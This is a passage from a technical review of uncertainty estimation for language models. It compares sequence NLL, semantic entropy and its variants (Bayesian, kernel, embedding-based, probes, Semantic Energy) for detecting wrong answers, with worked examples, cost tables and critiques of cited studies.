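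Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation by training small add-ons to base models from the Qwen2.5 family. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question, without the reasoning. Models were better calibrated when their add-ons did this well. The test doesn't require the right answers, so in principle it can predict calibration on questions that nobody has marked.

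When a model reasons before answering, the NLL of its final answer mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the reasoning above it. Once the reasoning ends with "12 + 6 = 18", the final "18" has a probability close to 1, even if 20 of 50 chains would have reached a different answer. The uncertainty about the result lies in the earlier tokens, where the chains diverge, and averaging the NLL over hundreds of tokens dilutes it.

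### Entropy that grows with length

Post-training can leave models overconfident, but base models have too much entropy when they generate long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the average NLL of its own text equals its average NLL on human text. They had base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters continue 5,000 examples each of Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens.

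As the text went on, the NLL per token stayed level or fell slightly on human text, but the entropy per token rose on the models' own text. This is probably because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next. The model eventually samples a token that was rare in its training data, and its later predictions become more spread out. The sequence NLL of a long reply therefore grows faster than its length, for a reason that has little to do with the question.

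For ordinary text, calibration error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have an error about 11% lower. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the error. Cao, Valiant and Liang link the difference to rare words. In a simplified model of training on m tokens, the chance of drawing a token seen only once shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. α is about 1 for ordinary text, which makes the exponent close to zero, and about 1.5 for code, which makes it −0.33.

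Instruction tuning and lower temperatures both reduced the entropy but raised the NLL on human text. The largest tuned models had too little entropy. The same mean NLL can therefore mean different things for a base model and its tuned version, or for a 20-token reply and a 1,000-token one.

These results are compatible with the finding that base models have good semantic calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues studied the final answers to questions, mostly in short replies, while Cao, Valiant and Liang studied all the uncertainty in long passages, including uncertainty about wording and what to mention next. A model can have too much entropy over a page of prose and still give the right share of its probability to a short answer such as "Paris".

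### Fitting a single temperature

If token probabilities are too sharp or too flat, the simplest repair is to change the temperature. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature per model and dataset by minimising a loss, such as NLL, on the tokens of reference answers to a set of questions. Then they sampled ten replies at that temperature, grouped them by meaning and tested the result on other questions.

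They did this for three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two comparison temperatures, 1 and 0.5, come from earlier work on semantic entropy. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for detecting wrong greedy answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, with each cluster weighted by its number of replies.

| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
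| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

The greedy answer is the same at every temperature, so these gains come from the uncertainty score alone. A fixed temperature of 0.5 gave most of the improvement over a temperature of 1. But when Lamb and colleagues weighted replies by their length-normalised likelihood, the fitted temperature scored 0.737 on Natural Questions, slightly below the 0.745 for the fixed 0.5. When they took the final answer from the largest cluster instead of from greedy decoding, the fitted temperature did better still, scoring 0.780 on SQuAD, but the temperature then also affected which answers they were marking.

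A single temperature can change the AUROC because it acts on the token probabilities before sampling. It moves probability between strings, and so between answers, by different amounts for different questions, as in the Canberra example. This can change the order of the confidences, whereas rescaling the confidences themselves would not.

Calibration improved as well, mainly on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models were already well calibrated on SQuAD, and the benefit there was mostly better ranking. More flexible methods, which fit a separate temperature for each token or separate adjustments for each word in the vocabulary, did less well overall. Lamb and colleagues suggest that such methods use their flexibility to fit filler words, which are numerous but contribute little to the answer.

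Calibration errors in the token probabilities therefore carry over into semantic entropy, and part of its reported advantage or disadvantage in any experiment may come from the temperature. All of these tests used short factual answers, so they don't show whether one fitted temperature would help with long replies.

### Near-zero token entropy in small models

The strongest published evidence that the score can fail comes from very small models. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Each small model could pass doubtful questions to a larger one. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset, Mudgal reports a mean token entropy below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers, so the score is saturated and can't separate them.

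Mudgal gives an example from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of a passage. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples at a temperature of 0.7 gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal concludes that the model was sure of each token but unsure of the answer.

That can't be right for a one-letter answer, because the answer is a single token and the two entropies describe the same distribution. Mudgal reports a probability above 0.999 for each token in such replies. If "D" had that probability, three or more of five samples would be other letters at most about once in 100 million tries. Averaging over a longer reply doesn't explain the result either. Over the full limit of 128 tokens, a mean that rounds to 0.000 bits allows a total of about 0.06 bits, and the model would then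 give a different reply from its first less than 1% of the time.

The two measurements must have come from different distributions, perhaps because of a difference in prompts or in how the software recorded the probabilities. Mudgal lists the same temperature for all experiments, so temperature is not an obvious explanation. The DeepSeek die rolls had a similar mismatch, with a recorded probability of 0.3 for a number that came up every time.

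There are other reasons for caution. The seven model pairs use only four small models, so the 35 combinations include only 20 distinct pairings of a small model with a dataset. Each result is based on 20 to 50 questions. The same 360-million-parameter model scored 70% on WinoGrande in one pairing and 40% in another. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, but on their own the small Qwen model scored at most 8% and the small Llama model 0%. This suggests that the software often failed to read their answers.

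Sending questions with high semantic entropy to the larger model changed accuracy by −20 to +50 percentage points. None of the seven approaches sent the same number of questions at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right questions and how much from using a better model. The method didn't help Gemma3-1B, because the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answers. Token entropy may well be uninformative in some small models, but this experiment doesn't establish that it misses uncertainty that sampling reveals.

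### Miscalibrated scores that still rank answers

Evidence from larger chat models suggests the opposite. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models of the time five sets of multiple-choice questions, using two prompt wordings, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be due to chance).

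For the ten most accurate models, the probabilities still separated right from wrong answers significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. There were exceptions, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which had an accuracy of 69% but an AUROC of 0.62.

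Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold for abstaining, which improved results substantially when wrong answers carried a penalty. So a user who doesn't trust a model's "90%" can still find the confidence level below which it is wrong too often. But the questions were multiple choice, the easiest setting for NLL because differences in wording don't affect the score, and the models tested are several generations old.

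Zenn and Geiping's newer study covers free-form replies from models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Across the questions in a dataset, replies with a higher sequence probability were usually more likely to be right. This relation was more consistent in post-trained models than in base models, some of which showed a strong negative relation on a test of following formatting instructions. If overconfidence after post-training generally ruined the ranking, the relation should have been less consistent in the post-trained models.

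These correlations can overstate how well probability predicts the accuracy of a single reply, because Zenn and Geiping sorted replies into ten bins by probability and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the scatter. If accuracy rose in even steps from 45% in the lowest bin to 55% in the highest, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the AUROC would be only about 0.54. The relation also disappeared among replies to the same question, where the more probable reply was not consistently better. Settings that produced more probable text did not reliably make it more accurate either. A low NLL can therefore suggest that the model is likely to answer a question well, but it does not show which of the model's answers to that question to prefer.

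### How closely the two scores agree in practice

The original warning was that miscalibration weakens the correlation between NLL and semantic entropy, which is a separate issue from how well NLL predicts errors. Published rank correlations between NLL and semantic entropy are hard to find, and comparisons of that correlation in well and poorly calibrated versions of one model are even harder to find. The warning is therefore mostly an inference from other results.

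*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how well token-level and semantic scores agree. It calculates correlations between many uncertainty scores for models that grade students' work, and finds strong ones among methods that count how often each grade recurs. Those methods use much the same evidence, so we can learn little about NLL from their agreement. *DEEPO* (2026), a training method that uses both semantic entropy and a token-level entropy, doesn't rely on a correlation between them. It argues that the method doesn't need one, and that a correlation wouldn't be enough to show that the two signals complement each other. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token and semantic scores because they fail in different cases, which implies imperfect agreement but doesn't measure it.

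AUROCs don't measure how much two scores differ in the way they order questions. Pishehvar and colleagues scored the same 250 GSM8K questions with semantic entropy and mean NLL and found that semantic entropy detected errors much better, so the two scores must have ordered some questions differently. But two scores with identical AUROCs could also order the questions differently, as long as each misranked the same number of pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

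A direct test would compute NLL and semantic entropy for the base, example-trained and DPO versions of one model, using the same questions and temperature, and compare the rank correlations between the two scores across versions. It would need questions with both one-word and free-text answers to separate the effect of miscalibration from that of wording. It would also have to handle ties. If all ten samples agree on 40% of the questions, semantic entropy ranks those questions equally, and its correlation with NLL can fall even if NLL still orders them sensibly.

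## Semantic entropy: sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

The earlier examples calculated semantic entropy from the probability of every possible reply. With a real model, researchers have to estimate it from a few sampled replies. The estimate depends on how many replies they sample, what temperature they use, how they group the replies by meaning and which formula they apply. Two papers can therefore report different semantic entropies for the same model and question.

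### Ten answers worked by hand

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method with three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from the model.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one cluster.
3. Add up the probabilities in each cluster and compute the entropy over the clusters.

The second step uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, as claim-conditioned probability does. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France" but not the reverse. The software puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

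The first answer starts a cluster. The software compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two answers entail each other, the later one joins that cluster. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one. Ten answers need from 9 comparisons if they all agree to 45 if they all differ. Each comparison takes two runs of the NLI model, so the total is between 18 and 90 runs.

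Suppose the model from the Australian example answers ten times at a temperature of 1.

| Answer | Times drawn | Probability of the string | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.400 | Canberra |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 3 | 0.267 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.150 | Sydney |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 1 | 0.123 | Sydney |

The simplest version of the score only counts. Seven answers are in the Canberra cluster and three in the Sydney cluster, so

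count-based entropy = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats

The likelihood-weighted version uses the strings' probabilities instead. The Canberra strings add up to 0.667 and the Sydney strings to 0.273. Together they make 0.940, because the sample doesn't contain every possible answer, so the software divides both by 0.940 to get shares of 0.709 and 0.291:

likelihood-weighted entropy = −0.709 ln 0.709 − 0.291 ln 0.291 = 0.60 nats

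The two versions nearly agree here, but details of the weighting can matter more than the choice between them. The sum should include each distinct string's probability only once. If the software adds that probability every time the string is drawn, probable strings get too much weight because they also tend to be drawn more often. In this example, Canberra's share would rise to 0.85 and the entropy would fall to 0.42 nats.

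Many implementations also replace each string's probability with a length-normalised one, the exponential of minus its mean NLL. The two long answers then get weights of 0.80 and 0.71 instead of 0.27 and 0.12, and the entropy becomes 0.68 nats, almost the maximum for two clusters. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* compared likelihood-weighted entropy with and without this step, but the results did not show which was better.

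### The 2024 version and longer texts

The count-based version, usually called discrete semantic entropy, comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published in *Nature* in 2024. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models that return no probabilities. It seems to perform about as well as the likelihood-weighted version. In the tests that *Kernel Language Entropy* reports for its two largest models, the AUROCs of the two versions were within 0.01 of each other on all five datasets.

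The *Nature* paper also extended the method to paragraphs. Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, even if they agree on nine out of ten facts, so ten sampled biographies would probably form ten clusters, with an entropy of 2.30 nats, whether they disagreed about one minor date or about everything.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to split the text into factual claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. The original model answered each question several times. They computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions about that claim. A claim gets a high score if the model gives conflicting answers to these questions.

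This approach locates doubtful claims within a text, but it takes a lot of computation. For a biography with 20 claims, a system that samples three answers to each of three questions per claim has to generate 180 extra answers.

### Temperature and the accuracy of the clusters

Kuhn and colleagues checked the clustering by labelling 300 answers from each of two datasets by hand. The NLI model correctly classified whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

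Those figures apply to answers that make sense. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61% in 100 cases checked by hand. At that temperature, length-normalised entropy detected errors on CoQA better than semantic entropy did.

A very low temperature causes the opposite problem. The answers become more accurate but also more alike, and a score based on disagreement needs some variety. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on both datasets, but it changes the quantity being estimated. If a model splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two one-word answers with different meanings, its semantic entropy is 0.61 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.43 at 0.5. Later studies often sample at 1 instead.

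Ten samples became the usual number because Kuhn and colleagues tested up to 20 and found little benefit beyond ten. The number of clusters alone also helps predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers' 30-billion-parameter model averaged 1.9 clusters on TriviaQA questions it answered correctly and 3.9 on those it got wrong. The cluster count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA the gap was wider (0.66 compared with 0.77).

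### What a small sample misses

The sample of ten does not include "Melbourne", which the model would answer about 2% of the time. A sample of ten would miss such an answer 81% of the time. Another 4% of the probability belongs to continuations that the example left unspecified. If those continuations all share a single meaning, distinct from the others, the true semantic entropy is 0.83 nats, compared with the 0.61 nats estimated from the sample counts.

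Count-based estimates are too low on average, and the error grows as the sample shrinks. Suppose a model has two equally probable answers and we sample twice. The estimate is zero if the samples agree and 0.69 nats if they differ, and each happens half the time. The average is therefore 0.35 nats, half the true value. Since two samples can produce only these two scores, they can sort questions into only two groups.

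Kuhn and colleagues' original formula has a different flaw. For M clusters it is

semantic entropy ≈ −(1/M) Σ ln p(cluster)

Entropy is an average over draws, so each cluster should be weighted by its share of the draws, but this formula weights all clusters equally. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, and both appear in the sample. The true entropy is 0.06 nats, but the formula gives 2.31, more than three times the maximum possible for two clusters.

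In their work on semantically diverse generation, Aichberger and colleagues inspected the code and showed that the estimator is biased, although Kuhn and colleagues call it unbiased. Drawing a string and noting its cluster samples directly from the distribution over clusters, so Aichberger and colleagues are not quite right to say that nobody can do this. The difficulty is that the cluster's probability is unknown. Their replacement first estimates the cluster probabilities and then uses the ordinary entropy formula, −Σ p ln p, as the worked example did.

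The correction raised the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.027 on CoQA and TriviaQA, across four sizes of OPT model. On TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences, it raised the AUROC from 0.41–0.51 to 0.78–0.90. The TruthfulQA figures need some caution because few answers may have counted as correct, since an answer had to overlap much more with a true reference than with any false one. But even the smaller gains on the other two datasets are as large as many of the differences that papers report between rival scores.

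### Getting more from each sample

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* treats the cluster probabilities as unknown and works out which values are plausible. If there are K possible meanings, and meaning j turned up cⱼ times in N samples, it represents its belief about their probabilities as a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + cⱼ, where α is a constant chosen in advance. The expected entropy is then

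ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + cⱼ) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

where ψ is again the digamma function. For the counts 7 and 3, with α set to 1, this gives 0.60 nats if only two meanings exist and 0.96 if there are four, two of them unseen. The assumed number of meanings clearly matters. The method averages over different numbers of meanings, weighted by how common each was in a training set. The tests used 200 training questions per model and dataset, drawn from a collection with 100 stored answers to each question.

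The string probabilities then rule out some values of the entropy. The sampled Canberra strings have a total probability of 0.667, so that meaning has a probability of at least 0.667. Sydney likewise has at least 0.273, which leaves at most 0.06 for unseen meanings. If there are four meanings in total, the entropy must be between 0.59 and 0.83 nats, which excludes the estimate of 0.96. The same reasoning makes the method usable with just one sample. If that answer has a probability of 0.95, the other meanings have a combined probability of at most 0.05.

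In tests with three models and four datasets, the Bayesian estimator needed 59% as many samples as the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC. Part of that reduction came from drawing more samples for questions where the estimate was still uncertain and fewer for the rest. With exactly two samples per question, its AUROC was on average 0.07 higher than the count-based version's. With five, the difference was under 0.02, so the Bayesian estimator helps mainly when there are few samples.

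Aichberger and colleagues try instead to find the missing meanings deliberately. Their method starts with one answer and looks for a token to replace. It ranks the possible replacements by three things:

- how much the original token contributes to the answer's meaning, according to the NLI model
- how far the replacement would push the meaning towards a contradiction
- how probable the language model considers the replacement

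The software makes the highest-ranked replacement, and the model writes the rest of the answer from there. In the long Canberra reply, replacing the last word with "Sydney" would immediately produce an answer with the second meaning.

Answers found in this way are not random draws, so each needs a weight to correct for the forced token. The weight is the probability the model originally gave that token, which is 0.30 for "Sydney". The derivation assumes that the method would always choose the same position to change, given the same opening words. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

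On CoQA, the method had found 74% more clusters than ordinary sampling by the tenth answer. It also used 15% to 33% less computation, depending on the dataset, because the model does not regenerate the text before the replaced token. But finding more clusters did not always improve error detection much. For the largest model, with the corrected formula used for both sampling methods, the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA, but only from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA.

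Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, steer the model at every token rather than at one. While the model writes a new answer, the software lowers the log-probability of each candidate token according to how closely the resulting text would match an earlier answer:

adjusted log-probability = log-probability − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

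Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary NLI models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained one to handle unfinished text, changing only 0.3% of its parameters. Each answer gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its probability under the adjusted sampling. If the two distributions differ greatly, a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate, so the method includes a further correction to reduce this noise.

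On four question-answering datasets, the method matched or beat the alternatives and covered more clusters with the same number of samples. But it moves much of the computation from the language model to the NLI model. If the software considers 20 candidates for each token of a ten-token answer and compares them with nine earlier answers, the tenth answer alone requires 3,600 NLI runs, although many of these can run in parallel.

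### Where the grouping goes wrong

A better entropy formula cannot correct errors in how the answers were grouped. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) evaluated the comparison step separately, with four tests of 1,000 answer pairs each. A good comparison model would give high similarity scores in the first two rows and low scores in the last two.

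| Comparison model | Pairs of answers | Same fact? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Two correct answers of very different length | Yes | 0.29 |
| NLI model | A full sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 |
| Sentence embeddings | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
| The language model's hidden states | Contradictory answers with the same ending | No | 0.87 |

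The NLI results are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of over 90% that Kuhn and colleagues found. The choice of pairs probably explains part of the difference. Kuhn and colleagues labelled answers as the model wrote them, and on TriviaQA the prompt contained ten examples of very short answers, so most replies would have had a similar form. Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differ in form. Chatbot answers often vary between a bare name and a full sentence, so this harder test may be closer to ordinary use.

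If the NLI model separated the short and long answers in the Australian example, the ten samples would form four clusters instead of two, and the count-based estimate would rise from 0.61 to 1.28 nats. That estimate would be an entropy over strings, which semantic entropy was designed to avoid.

Clusters can also depend on the order of the answers, because an NLI model's judgements of equivalence may not be transitive. Suppose the model classifies "about 1945" as equivalent to both "1945" and "the mid-1940s", but doesn't classify those two as equivalent to each other. If "about 1945" comes first, all three answers form one cluster and the entropy is zero. If "1945" comes first, "the mid-1940s" starts a second cluster and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but saw no noticeable effect when they inspected their clusters.

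### Degrees of similarity

Even perfect clusters treat all differences as equal. An answer of "Granny Smith" is much closer to "apple" than to "house", but semantic entropy counts all three as simply different. *Kernel Language Entropy* replaces the clusters with a matrix of similarities between answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy of that matrix, which is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the matrix's eigenvalues, λᵢ:

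kernel language entropy = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

For two answers with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats when k is 0, the same as for two separate clusters. It falls to 0.56 nats when k is 0.5, 0.33 when k is 0.8, and zero when k is 1.

Semantic entropy is the special case in which answers in the same cluster are treated as identical and answers in different clusters as unrelated. The non-zero eigenvalues are then the cluster probabilities. In the general case, the method links the answers in a network, where entailment counts as a full link, a neutral judgement as half a link and a contradiction as no link. A formula for how heat spreads through a network then turns the links into similarities, so two answers can be similar because both resemble a third.

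Across 60 combinations of model and dataset, the method beat semantic entropy significantly more often than it lost. With Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions. With Falcon 40B Instruct on Natural Questions, it fell from 0.78 to 0.76. The method still requires the same samples and NLI comparisons, so it inherits any errors the NLI model makes.

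### Clustering without an entailment model

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the NLI model with sentence embeddings. An encoder turns each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups nearby answers around a medoid, an actual answer that represents the group. The software tries different numbers of clusters, rejects any result with a cluster that is too loose, and favors tight clusters that are far apart. Someone checking the score can read the medoids to see how the model's answers differed in meaning.

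The method had the best or equal best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but many of the margins were within the error bars. With Falcon 7B on TriviaQA, for example, it scored 0.796 and semantic entropy scored 0.791, each with an error of 0.02. Raveendran and colleagues also chose the clustering thresholds separately for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. In the same tests, kernel language entropy did worse than semantic entropy in eight of the ten combinations involving Falcon 7B and the base version of Llama 2 7B, so its earlier advantage doesn't hold for every model.

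Two features of the procedure could distort the entropy. The search starts at two clusters, and the software uses a single cluster only if all the embeddings are practically identical, so it would split ten different wordings of one answer into at least two groups. The formula for cluster probabilities also adds a string's probability each time the string appears in the sample, which lowered the entropy from 0.60 to 0.42 nats in the Australian example. Both problems should be milder on benchmarks that ask for very short answers, as these did, because the model often repeats the same string.

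Embedding distance may also fail to separate contradictory answers, which had an average similarity of 0.91 in Hoche and colleagues' test. At that similarity, two embeddings scaled to length 1 are 0.42 apart, and a cluster of just those two answers has an average distance of 0.21 from its medoid. That cluster would count as loose under Raveendran and colleagues' thresholds for three of their models, which averaged 0.11 to 0.16, but not under those for Llama 2 7B Chat, which averaged 0.23. The two studies may have used different encoders, so the actual distances could differ.

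Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison step, not the entropy formula, limits these methods. They argue that this step should test for factual equivalence, meaning that two answers give the same fact in reply to the question, whatever else they say. To train an encoder for this, they sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B to questions from one dataset and had a larger model mark them right or wrong. They trained the encoder to place two right answers to a question close together and to separate right answers from wrong ones.

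This avoids labelling equivalence by hand, but it assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false when a question has several correct answers. The training data also contain no pairs of wrong answers marked as equivalent, but Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder still groups identical wrong answers together.

They tested the encoder with six other models, three of which also take images, on questions from datasets not used in training. It improved results in 120 of 126 combinations of score, model and dataset. The table shows AUROCs averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

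| Score | Original comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Count-based semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |

These gains are large and came from changing only the comparison, but the starting point was unusually low. Semantic entropy with the NLI model averaged 0.58 on TriviaQA here, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for Llama 2 70B Chat, Falcon 40B, Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B in the two studies above. The models and prompts differed, and if the answers varied more in length, the NLI model may have split more of them into separate clusters. The trained encoder would probably help less where the NLI model already works well.

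Training the encoder on the answers alone lowered the average AUROC of a related similarity score from 0.759 to 0.742, so including the question helped modestly. Kernel language entropy also kept an advantage of 0.03 over semantic entropy when both used the trained encoder, so the formula still matters somewhat.

### Predicting the score from hidden states

Sampling accounts for most of the computation in all these methods. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues sampled answers only to prepare training data. They computed semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions and labelled each result high or low. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict that label from the language model's hidden states. For a new question, the probe needs only the hidden states from a single run of the model.

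The training labels come from how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, so nobody has to mark answers right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes transferred to new kinds of question better than probes trained directly to predict correctness. But a probe only approximates the score it was trained on, so it tends to reproduce that score's mistakes. It also requires access to hidden states, which rules out most closed models.

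### Separating questions on which all samples agree

Semantic entropy gives a score of zero to every question on which all the samples agree. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to distinguish between such questions by using logits instead of probabilities. They sample and cluster answers as before. For each answer they take the average logit of its chosen tokens, and for each cluster they compute

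energy = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of each answer in the cluster)

where n is the number of answers sampled for the question, including those in other clusters. Lower energy is supposed to mean greater certainty. The formula amounts to the cluster's share of the samples multiplied by its average logit, with a minus sign. If all the samples agree, a cluster with an average logit of 20 has an energy of −20, and one with an average of 15 has an energy of −15, so the score can separate two questions that both have a semantic entropy of zero.

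Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy on two models, using one Chinese and one English set of questions. Its AUROC was 0.028 to 0.059 higher than that of semantic entropy. On questions where all the samples agreed, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, which is no better than guessing. Semantic Energy reached between 0.59 and 0.67 on these questions, but still misranked at least a third of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

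Semantic entropy was the only baseline. Token NLLs might break the ties just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that raw logits are needed.

Logits also have no fixed zero point, which is a problem for both this method and LogTokU. Suppose one question has a cluster with 70% of the samples and an average logit of 20, and another question has a single cluster with an average logit of 13. Their energies are −14 and −13, so the first cluster looks more certain. Adding 10 to every logit changes none of the model's probabilities, but the energies become −21 and −23, so the second cluster now looks more certain.

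### The cost of each version

The table assumes ten sampled answers, except for methods designed to need fewer. The number of NLI runs depends on how many clusters the answers form.

| Version | Sampled answers | Extra model runs | What the language model must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based semantic entropy | 10 | 18 to 90 NLI runs | Text |
| Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy | 10 | 18 to 90 NLI runs | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens |
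| Bayesian estimator | About 6 on average | About 10 to 30 NLI runs | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens |
| Token replacement (Aichberger and colleagues) | 10, most of them only partly regenerated | 18 to 90 NLI runs, plus one pass to rank the replacements | Next-token probabilities and control over the text so far |
| Diversity-steered sampling | 10 | NLI runs for candidates at every token, plus clustering | Next-token probabilities and control over sampling |
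| Kernel language entropy | 10 | 90 NLI runs | Text |
| Embedding Semantic Entropy | 10 | 10 encoder runs | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens |
| Count-based entropy with the factual-equivalence encoder | 10 | 10 encoder runs | Text |
| Semantic entropy probe | None after training | One small linear classifier | Hidden states |
| Semantic Energy | 10 | Same clustering as semantic entropy | Logits of chosen tokens |

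Kuhn and colleagues considered that clustering took little computation, since one comparison by a small NLI model took less time than generating a single token with their large language model. Clustering takes a larger share of the total time with smaller language models and more samples. With 20 answers per question, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.18 seconds for semantic entropy with an NLI model and 0.03 seconds with their encoder, not counting the time to generate the answers.

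Generating the answers remains the larger obstacle for most users. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* describes ten generations per question as requiring too much computation in many practical cases. *Kernel Language Entropy* considers the extra samples worthwhile in safety-critical work, where an undetected error could be worse than the added computation.

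## Which score better predicts wrong answers

Semantic entropy usually requires ten sampled answers per question, whereas the NLL of a greedy answer requires no sampling. The extra computation is worthwhile only if semantic entropy identifies more errors. Most studies test this by comparing AUROCs, and semantic entropy usually scores higher than sequence entropy. It outperforms the greedy answer's NLL less consistently. The greedy answer's NLL does about as well when the model answers in a few words, but it tends to do worse when the model reasons first or works through several steps.

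### Semantic entropy against sequence entropy

Kuhn and colleagues first argued for semantic entropy in 2023, using OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than sequence entropy on both. On TriviaQA, the difference grew with model size.

The other baselines were length-normalised entropy, the average word overlap between sampled answers, and P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. The plain NLL of a single answer was not among the baselines. Kuhn and colleagues cited Jiang and colleagues, who had found only a weak correlation between an answer's log-likelihood and its correctness.

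### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues ran the missing comparison when they proposed G-NLL, a score they derived from the zero-one loss. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba, each in base and instruction-tuned form. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary maths word problems. Each model answered in a short phrase and, separately, in a full sentence.

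G-NLL used only the greedy answer. The other measures used ten sampled answers, drawn at whichever of three temperatures had worked best on held-out questions. A short answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference (an F1 score) was above 0.5. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also judged the short answers, and it alone judged the full-sentence answers.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models and three datasets.

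| Score | Answers used | Short, word overlap | Short, model as judge | Full sentence, model as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 greedy | 0.826 | 0.719 | 0.617 | 0.721 |
| Count-based semantic entropy | 10 sampled | 0.807 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.707 |
| Sequence entropy | 10 sampled | 0.779 | 0.690 | 0.562 | 0.677 |

Across 18 settings (six models, each with three ways of answering and marking), G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13, but its lead over the best of five sampling-based scores was statistically significant in only five. A sampling-based score did better in all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama. The widest gap there was on full sentences, where G-NLL scored 0.562 and count-based semantic entropy scored 0.600. G-NLL was also narrowly behind on full sentences from both versions of Falcon Mamba.

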